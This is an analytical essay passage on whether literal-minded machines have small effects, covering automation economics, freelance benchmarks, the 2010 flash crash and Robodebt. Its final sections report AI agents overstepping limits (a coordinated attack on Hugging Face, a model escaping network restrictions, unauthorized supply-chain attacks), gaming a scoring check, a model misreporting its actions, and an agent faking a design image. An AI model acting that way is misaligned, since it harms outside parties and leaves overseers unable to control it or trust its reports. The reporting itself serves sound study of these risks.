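By 2003, computers had taken over much of the calculating and coordinating that bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators used to do, and none of that software understood what anyone wanted. Much of it also acted independently in the sense that matters for step 5. A cash machine, for example, dispenses money without anyone at the bank approving each withdrawal.

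Autor and colleagues pointed out that a machine can replace much of a person's work without doing everything the person does. Cash machines took over many of the functions of bank tellers, though they couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation. Employers can also change the surroundings to suit the machine. The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1960 that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. If an assembly line brings every windscreen to exactly the same spot, the robot doesn't need to be able to find it.

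This weakens step 3 as a premise about the economy. Nobody can spell out every detail needed to act in the open world, but employers can often move the work to a more controlled setting.

Businesses found literal machines useful. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* reports that computers, other information equipment and software rose from about 8 per cent of American private investment, excluding housing, in 1950 to more than 30 per cent in 2012. Its author, Autor, warned that this didn't mean computers were suited to every task. But it suggests that machines can matter a lot even if people have to spell everything out for them.

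### Polanyi's paradox

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, nobody can acquire a driver's skill just by studying the theory of the motor car. Autor (2014) used the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the idea that people's tacit knowledge of how the world works often exceeds what they can explain.

If people can't say how they do something, a programmer can't write the rules for it. Autor therefore thought the challenges of replacing people with machines in tasks that require adaptability, common sense and creativity "remain immense". He also thought commentators exaggerated how many people machines would replace and overlooked how much machines would help the rest.

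Autor thought machines might get around the paradox by inferring the unstated rules from human examples. Samuel had done this on a small scale in the 1960s with records of good checkers games. In 2003, Autor and colleagues had mentioned neural networks only in a footnote, as a technology that had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

### Which predictions held

The 2003 paper's examples of tasks beyond explicit rules included reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque, driving through a city, solving novel problems and forming persuasive arguments. Machines now read handwriting, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. Language models write persuasive arguments and solve many problems they haven't seen before. The observation about tacit knowledge was right, since programmers still can't write down the rules for most of these tasks, but machines can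 now do them without written rules.

Autor and colleagues qualified their list of nonroutine tasks with "at present" and "(yet)". People who cite the old list as a permanent limit leave those words out.

Creativity has been a poor predictor of which work resists automation. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, reports that AI agents tested on real freelance projects do best at making sound effects, logos and advertisements, writing reports, and finding and organizing data. Few designers could state the rules for a good logo, yet the agents handle logos better than programming, which consists of writing explicit rules and still often goes wrong.

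Autor's prediction about adaptability has held up better, especially for physical work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system, Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. That is impressive, but it still means about 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts, and a car factory is the sort of controlled environment Simon had in mind. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* relays Anthropic's claim that its Claude Fable 5.2 model can control robots in tasks it was never trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, but a demonstration video is weak evidence of how a robot would do in Nora's kitchen.

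### Why a machine's work falls short

A machine may fail at a job that a person could do for reasons other than poor instructions. Suppose the shop manager asks an agent to produce a printed catalogue.

| Bottleneck | What happens in the shop | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing instructions or context | The catalogue shows beach towels, because the agent doesn't know it is for Christmas | Telling the agent, or giving it a way to find out |
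| Unreliable work | The agent knows it is for Christmas, but gets one price in ten wrong | A better agent |
| Human review | The catalogue is fine, but waits three weeks for the manager to check it | Quicker checking |
| Weak demand | The catalogue goes out on time and nobody wants what is in it | More interested customers |

Of these bottlenecks, only missing instructions or context would support step 4. The others can also keep a machine's effects small, but they are unrelated to taking instructions literally.

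### Whole freelance projects

The freelance test in which agents did well at logos comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The test has 240 projects, most of them work that freelancers had already done for clients. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the freelancer's finished work. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, but some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

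An agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in July 2026. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent and the next two models were at 21.3 and 20.8 per cent, according to Welingelichte Kringen.

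Missing instructions probably don't explain most of the failures. Mazeika and colleagues got each brief and its files from the freelancer who had done the job, and took this to ensure that they contained enough information. A freelancer may still have learned something from the client and forgotten to mention it. The rise in the scores is better evidence. The best score grew to more than 16 times its original level on the same projects, so most of the projects that agents now complete must have been possible from the brief and files all along. Perhaps some briefs did leave things out and newer models are better at working out what was missing, but then machines are succeeding at tasks that nobody spelled out, which contradicts step 4 just as much.

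Most of the failures that the Center for AI Safety describes are cases of poor-quality work. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of it. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. Perhaps nobody had told Fable 5 what professional prongs look like, but a human jeweller probably wouldn't have needed to be told.

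The agents also got more help over time. In the July tests, each had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticized the work and sent it back for changes, because agents tend to overrate their own work. Some of the improvement since 2025 therefore comes from better tools and working setups rather than better models.

The Center for AI Safety says the best score has been doubling every three months. That pace can't last long, because two more doublings would take the score past 100 per cent. The index covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance platform it mainly draws on. It leaves out physical work and projects that require talking to people.

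### When the machine has to find the context

The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client, so it leaves out much of the work in which missing instructions would matter most. Brand and Burnham (2026) made a similar criticism of this index and two other tests, GDPval and APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They thought that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained.

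Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried to test models on something closer to real jobs by giving them its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average, which means they met about two-thirds of the marking criteria, not that they finished two-thirds of the tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up with six models, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

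Scores are much lower on GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released that month. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners in fields such as chip design, law and finance. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model at launch completed 12 per cent of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In one finance exercise, a fund is buying about 62 per cent of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files.

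GDPval, an earlier test from OpenAI, puts every detail the model needs into the prompt, whereas in GDPx the model has to find the context itself. Models do worse on GDPx, but it also has longer tasks, different fields and different marking, so comparing the scores can't show how much the missing context matters.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues with incomplete coding instructions is a fairer comparison, because the tasks stayed the same and only the instructions changed. Leaving out most of the requirements made the leading models fail far more often. So missing information limits what the models can do, and this experiment is the best evidence for step 4.

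However, a machine may be able to find information that nobody has stated to it. The facts about the snack company are in the files, and a junior associate at the fund would also have to read the files and work out what matters. A model that fails at this needs to get better at searching and judging. If it does, people won't have to give it more detailed instructions than they do now.

Even very capable models can misjudge what a user wants. SemiAnalysis put GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of GDPx in late November, but the blogger thezvi complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems yet has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted it to do. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative. It suggests that a model's understanding of requests doesn't automatically improve with its other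 abilities.

A machine can also do a lot of work from an instruction that leaves most of the details open. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. He didn't say what kind of business. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, produced the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with proposed prices.

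Mollick left out nearly every detail, and the model still produced something coherent. If the business doesn't earn $20,000, it will most likely be because too few sales reps want to pay for it, and a longer request wouldn't necessarily have changed that.

### Checking the work

An agent that does good work only some of the time can still save time if checking is quick. Suppose a job takes a person T hours, checking an agent's attempt takes k hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the attempt fails, the person has to do the job from scratch. Using the agent takes k + (1 − p) × T hours of human time on average, so it saves time when

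k < p × T

The median job in the Remote Labor Index takes a person 11.5 hours. For a job of that length, an agent that succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time is worth trying only if checking its work takes less than about 17 minutes. If the agent succeeds 41.3 per cent of the time, checking can take up to about four and three-quarter hours. Both limits assume that the agent is as likely to succeed at this job as at the others. That is roughly true with respect to length, because the Center for AI Safety found in July that agents didn't do worse on projects that had taken people longer.

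Running Fable 5 also costs money. The July tests allowed up to $150 per project for it, three-quarters of the $200 that the median project had cost.

Machines can't yet do all the checking either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the finished work and decided whether a client would accept it. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, but human evaluators passed only 6.3 per cent. To catch the fake picture of the bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect it, and agents are still bad at using the software for that. The automated judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

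People at OpenAI also still have to step in on some of the long tasks they give to agents, according to the company's September 2026 report on research acceleration. The number of interventions alone doesn't tell us much about step 4, because someone might step in to supply a fact missing from the request, but also to correct a careless mistake or approve a risky action.

Review can also explain why faster work doesn't always produce a matching increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased the amount of code people wrote by more than it increased the amount of software they released. Suppose a team needs ten days for each release, four for writing code and six for deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing four times as fast, a release takes seven days instead of ten, so the team releases only about 43 per cent more software.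 Some of the gap in the study may have other causes, such as bad code or a shortage of ideas worth releasing.

Research at AI companies seems to be getting a similar partial speedup. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that AI was accelerating AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. At 1.9, work that used to take 100 days takes about 53, which is a large effect for systems that still need a lot of supervision.

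### What has happened to freelance work

Clients can stop hiring people for some jobs before machines can do all of them. In early 2026, Upwork's managers told investors that AI was noticeably reducing activity on contracts worth $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article also cites the data firm Vollna, which analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found that postings had fallen in 11 of the 12 main categories, including by 32 per cent in writing, 27 per cent in IT and networking, and 20 per cent in translation.

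Beginners seem to have lost the most. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market. This doesn't prove that AI was the cause, since clients may have cut spending for other reasons. But a general cut wouldn't obviously hit beginners' work hardest, whereas AI is good at much of that work.

This gives step 4 some support. A client who wants an ordinary document translated has to explain very little, because the document contains nearly everything the translator needs. Machines may be taking over jobs like this first partly because the jobs are easy to specify, although the client still doesn't explain how to translate any of the sentences.

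Some freelancers have gained, as the 2003 model would predict. Huxiu describes an experienced marketing consultant who used AI to take on twice as many clients while earning 20 per cent more per hour. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in a year, although the average income per contract fell by 13 per cent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both findings can be true, because a kind of project can pay less than it did a year ago and still pay more than other work. OpenAI and Upwork both have an interest in showing that AI creates work.

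Outside the freelance market, companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The true number could be lower, because some companies may blame AI for cuts caused by poor sales, or higher, because others may replace people with AI without announcing it.

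Only some of this counts as an independent effect of machines. A restaurant owner who has a chatbot translate her menu and checks every line is using it as a tool. If she can't read the other language and sends the translation straight to the printer, the chatbot determines all the wording her customers read.

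## Can literal-minded machines have large effects on their own?

A restaurant owner who prints a machine translation of her menu that she can't read has let a machine act independently, but the worst result is probably that a customer orders the wrong dish. Step 5 of the argument (the independent effect of machines on society stays small) assumes that the stakes generally stay this low. They could stay low because people don't leave important matters to machines with poor understanding, or because such machines can't do much on their own.

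### Experts at one thing

The Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy defended something close to this. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), he argued that people should worry about machines that are too dumb, not machines that are too smart. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence isn't a single scale, like IQ, that machines are gradually climbing. It comes in many kinds, and an AI system can be superb at one and have none of the others.
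2. This won't change soon, because general intelligence needs common-sense reasoning, and researchers still face many intractable problems there.
3. Machines will therefore take over work as a collection of narrow systems. People will have to coordinate them, recognize when one is out of its depth, and deal with the exceptions.
4. The danger is that people see a machine excel at one thing and trust it with others. A medical system might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it doesn't cover.
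5. Mistakes like that threaten individuals, but not humanity.

Bundy made the third point about jobs, not danger, but his conclusion depends on something like it, because a narrow system is safe only while somebody is watching for the cases it can't handle.

The conclusion is also weaker than step 5. A machine could wipe out the savings of a million people without threatening humanity, and Bundy expected automation to make workers much more productive. Anyone who cites him for the view that machines will have little effect on society overstates his claim.

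As evidence that machines are narrow, he cited four famous systems: the chess computer Deep Blue, the self-driving car Boss, the quiz-show winner Watson, and AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go. None of them could do what the others did, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo needed a person to move the pieces. A reply in Communications of the ACM, the journal that had published the essay, objected that the four systems gave an incomplete picture and pointed to recent progress in recognizing images and speech.

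The premise about narrowness is now the least accurate, since a single language model can repair software, write reports and plan a business. Machines also need less coordination by people than they once did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, states that its GPT-6 Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems "without a person guiding each step". This is the company's assessment of its own model, but no one could have plausibly claimed the same of Watson.

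Bundy expected the areas where AI works to widen and the areas where it is dumb to narrow without disappearing. That fairly describes coding agents that fix difficult bugs but don't notice that a report leaves out a vital fact. He also wanted designers to make their systems warn users when a task was beyond the system's abilities, and many systems still don't.

### The weapons exception

Bundy allowed that a dumb machine could threaten humanity in one case, if people were stupid enough to let it launch weapons of mass destruction by itself.

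Bundy thought the United States had come close to this in 1983, when Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, also known as "Star Wars". Satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch, and lasers would destroy the missiles before they reached orbit. The system would have only seconds to act, so no person could check its decision. He and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that would start the war the system was meant to prevent.

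Bundy mentions that the moonrise set off the alarm at Thule and that a flock of geese triggered a missile-warning system. People were in a position to call off any retaliation.

Human confirmation matters a great deal here, even if false alarms are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a system checks for a launch once a minute and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. There are about 5.3 million minutes in ten years, so it would raise about five false alarms in that time. An officer who has to confirm each alarm could prevent a mistaken attack all five times, but a system that fires automatically would attack at the first false alarm.

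Bundy says that British defence scientists working on the project admitted they shared this analysis, and that the Americans quietly changed the initiative into a more sensible one. He was one of the campaigners, so he may overestimate the argument's influence.

The exception greatly weakens his general claim. The machine in it is as narrow as those in his other examples, but it endangers everyone because of what people have connected it to. So "dumb machines threaten individuals, not humanity" is true only as long as people are careful about what they let dumb machines control.

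### Authority, speed and number of copies

On a rival view, a machine's effect depends on its understanding, but also on how much authority people delegate to it, how fast it works and how many copies are running. A simple calculation makes this clearer. The number of wrong decisions before somebody stops the machine is

wrong decisions = n × r × t × e

where n is the number of copies, r is how many decisions each makes per hour, t is how many hours pass before somebody steps in, and e is the share of decisions that are wrong.

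Suppose a clerk decides 10 cases an hour, gets 5 per cent of them wrong, and has a supervisor who reviews the work after 40 hours. By then the clerk has made 10 × 40 × 0.05 = 20 mistakes. A program gets only 1 per cent wrong, but the office runs 100 copies, each deciding 100 cases an hour. In 40 hours, the copies make 100 × 100 × 40 × 0.01 = 4,000 mistakes. If each mistake does the same harm, the program does 200 times as much damage as the clerk, even though its error rate is one-fifth of the clerk's.

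Machines that understood instructions better would make mistakes less often. But people choose how many copies to run, how soon to check them, and whether a mistake means a badly worded letter or an empty bank account. Good decisions also have larger effects when there are more copies and higher stakes, which is why offices buy such programs.

The calculation leaves out one thing, which is that machines can react to each other's mistakes.

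### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports the investigation by staff of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm, a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The program sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and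 the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

The rule about volume went wrong because high-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program's sales target for the next minute is about 900. If the firms' trading pushes the volume up to 50,000, the target rises to 4,500, even though no new buyers have turned up.

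The price of the E-Mini fell more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and the fall spread to ordinary shares. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, which briefly wiped out $1 trillion, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

This fits the programmers' saying well. The company presumably wanted a decent price, but the program followed its instructions, which included nothing about price. The effect was so large because of that omission.

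People decided to sell, chose the amount and picked the program's settings. After that, programs of this type often run without human intervention, according to CFTC testimony from that month, so this one probably ran on its own for most of the 20 minutes. But people also made the crash worse. When falling prices triggered automatic pauses in many firms' trading systems, traders at those firms assessed the risks and a significant number stopped trading altogether, which left some shares with almost no buyers.

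How much the program was to blame is also disputed. CME Group maintained that the E-Mini market, where the program was selling, kept absorbing orders in an orderly way and held up better than the market in a fund that tracks the same index. CME runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, so it had an obvious interest in saying this.

By 3 pm, most prices had returned to sensible levels. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier levels, but sales at half price stood. An automatic five-second pause in trading, another simple rule that required no understanding, had stopped the fall in the E-Mini.

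### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted much longer and hurt people who had far less money. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits.

Australian law based these benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. But the tax office's records showed what employers had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme divided this income evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

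Suppose Grace works for half the year, earning A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Her A$13,000 averages out at A$500 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 (an invented rule), the system calculates that she received A$200 too much in each fortnight on benefit. It bills her for 13 × A$200 = A$2,600, plus a 10 per cent penalty of A$260, although she owes nothing.

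The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. One mother told the court that her son died by suicide after a demand for a debt she says he didn't owe. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, and The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

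The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined how this happened, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Before Robodebt, the department compared its records with the tax office's, but when they didn't match, an officer looked at the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. The new scheme began with plans for 866,857 reviews, which would have taken about 43 years at the old rate.

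The savings depended on removing those officers. The department aimed to reduce human involvement and preferably eliminate it, and it left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. In its trials, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. When someone didn't respond, the system averaged their income and raised a debt.

Robodebt was much less independent than the selling program in one sense, because people chose the averaging rule and kept it. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and contained a false statement that the method of assessing income wouldn't change. In an early version, staff did the work by hand and also relied on the tax office's figure when people didn't reply. The computer applied the rule that officials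 had chosen, so the problem wasn't that it misunderstood its instructions.

But no person decided that Grace, or most of the real people in her position, owed money. Under the definition used here, the system acted independently hundreds of thousands of times, within a policy that people had made. The false debts would not have existed without that policy, but automation made them far more numerous.

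The case also exposes a weakness in Bundy's third premise, that people would have to deal with the exceptions. The work won't go well unless they do, but an employer may not pay them to do it. The Royal Commission recommended a clear way for people to get automated decisions reviewed, access for independent experts to examine the rules, and possibly a new body to audit the systems.

### Agents that acted without permission

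Unlike the selling program and Robodebt, AI agents in 2026 did things that nobody had set them up to do.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and wasn't part of the test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

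Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have grown out of an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. One agent organized much of the effort and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. Their reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but they joined in regardless.

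This counts against step 2 (people must tell a computer every detail) as well as step 5, and against Bundy's expectation that people would have to do the coordinating. OpenAI had supplied the tasks and the tools, but nobody had told the agents to find each other, divide up the work or attack another company.

The agents didn't understand their situation well. Within hours they had worked out a way to produce the answers they needed, but they believed the scoring system would disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented.

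METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions unless noted. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They studied how the agents behind the attack behaved, but not how much the attack harmed Hugging Face, so the report can't show that the attack, which affected far fewer people than Robodebt, had a large effect on society.

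According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. These attacks took place only in simulations, and three models are too few to establish a trend. But the result suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily be better at respecting limits.

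### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

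Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance between laziness and overstepping. Suppose the shop manager asks an agent to update the credit limits, and the agent finds that it needs a password. A lazy agent gives up, while one that oversteps finds the manager's password in an old email and uses it. Training an agent not to give up may well encourage it to overstep.

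The second agent is right that the manager wants the limits updated, but wrong about what she permits. An agent can make that mistake even when it understands her wishes perfectly.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. That claim is about the quality of the model's work, so it doesn't show whether the model stays within its authority.

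OpenAI has also changed how it contains models during training. On 20 September, a research model in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this after 15 minutes, but according to Mint, the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, and they no longer have internet access during training. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a new control system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This reduces t in the calculation above, but it doesn't improve the model's understanding, and someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

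### Is overreach now the bigger obstacle?

Overreach probably limits the deployment of the most capable agents more than literalness does. OpenAI held back a finished model because of overreach, and it interrupted training because an agent had escaped its restrictions. According to ITHome, the company also says that requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour during training slows its releases. None of these measures was a response to a model that took its instructions too literally.

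But these are one company's decisions about its most advanced systems, and they get more news coverage than a manager's decision to stop using an agent that keeps misreading her requests. In ordinary offices, missing context, careless mistakes and slow checking probably still keep more work away from agents than the fear that they will break into something. The delay to Astra was also short, since the next version came out less than two months after OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1.

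Comparing the two obstacles properly would require asking many firms why they kept particular tasks away from agents. It would also help to know how often agents overstep. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. In the July test, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority, though many of the others may never have found the board.

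The causes are also unclear. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including how training produced the behaviour. Outsiders still often have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what they have fixed. In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by late October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced only on 16 November that four outside groups, including METR, would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company.
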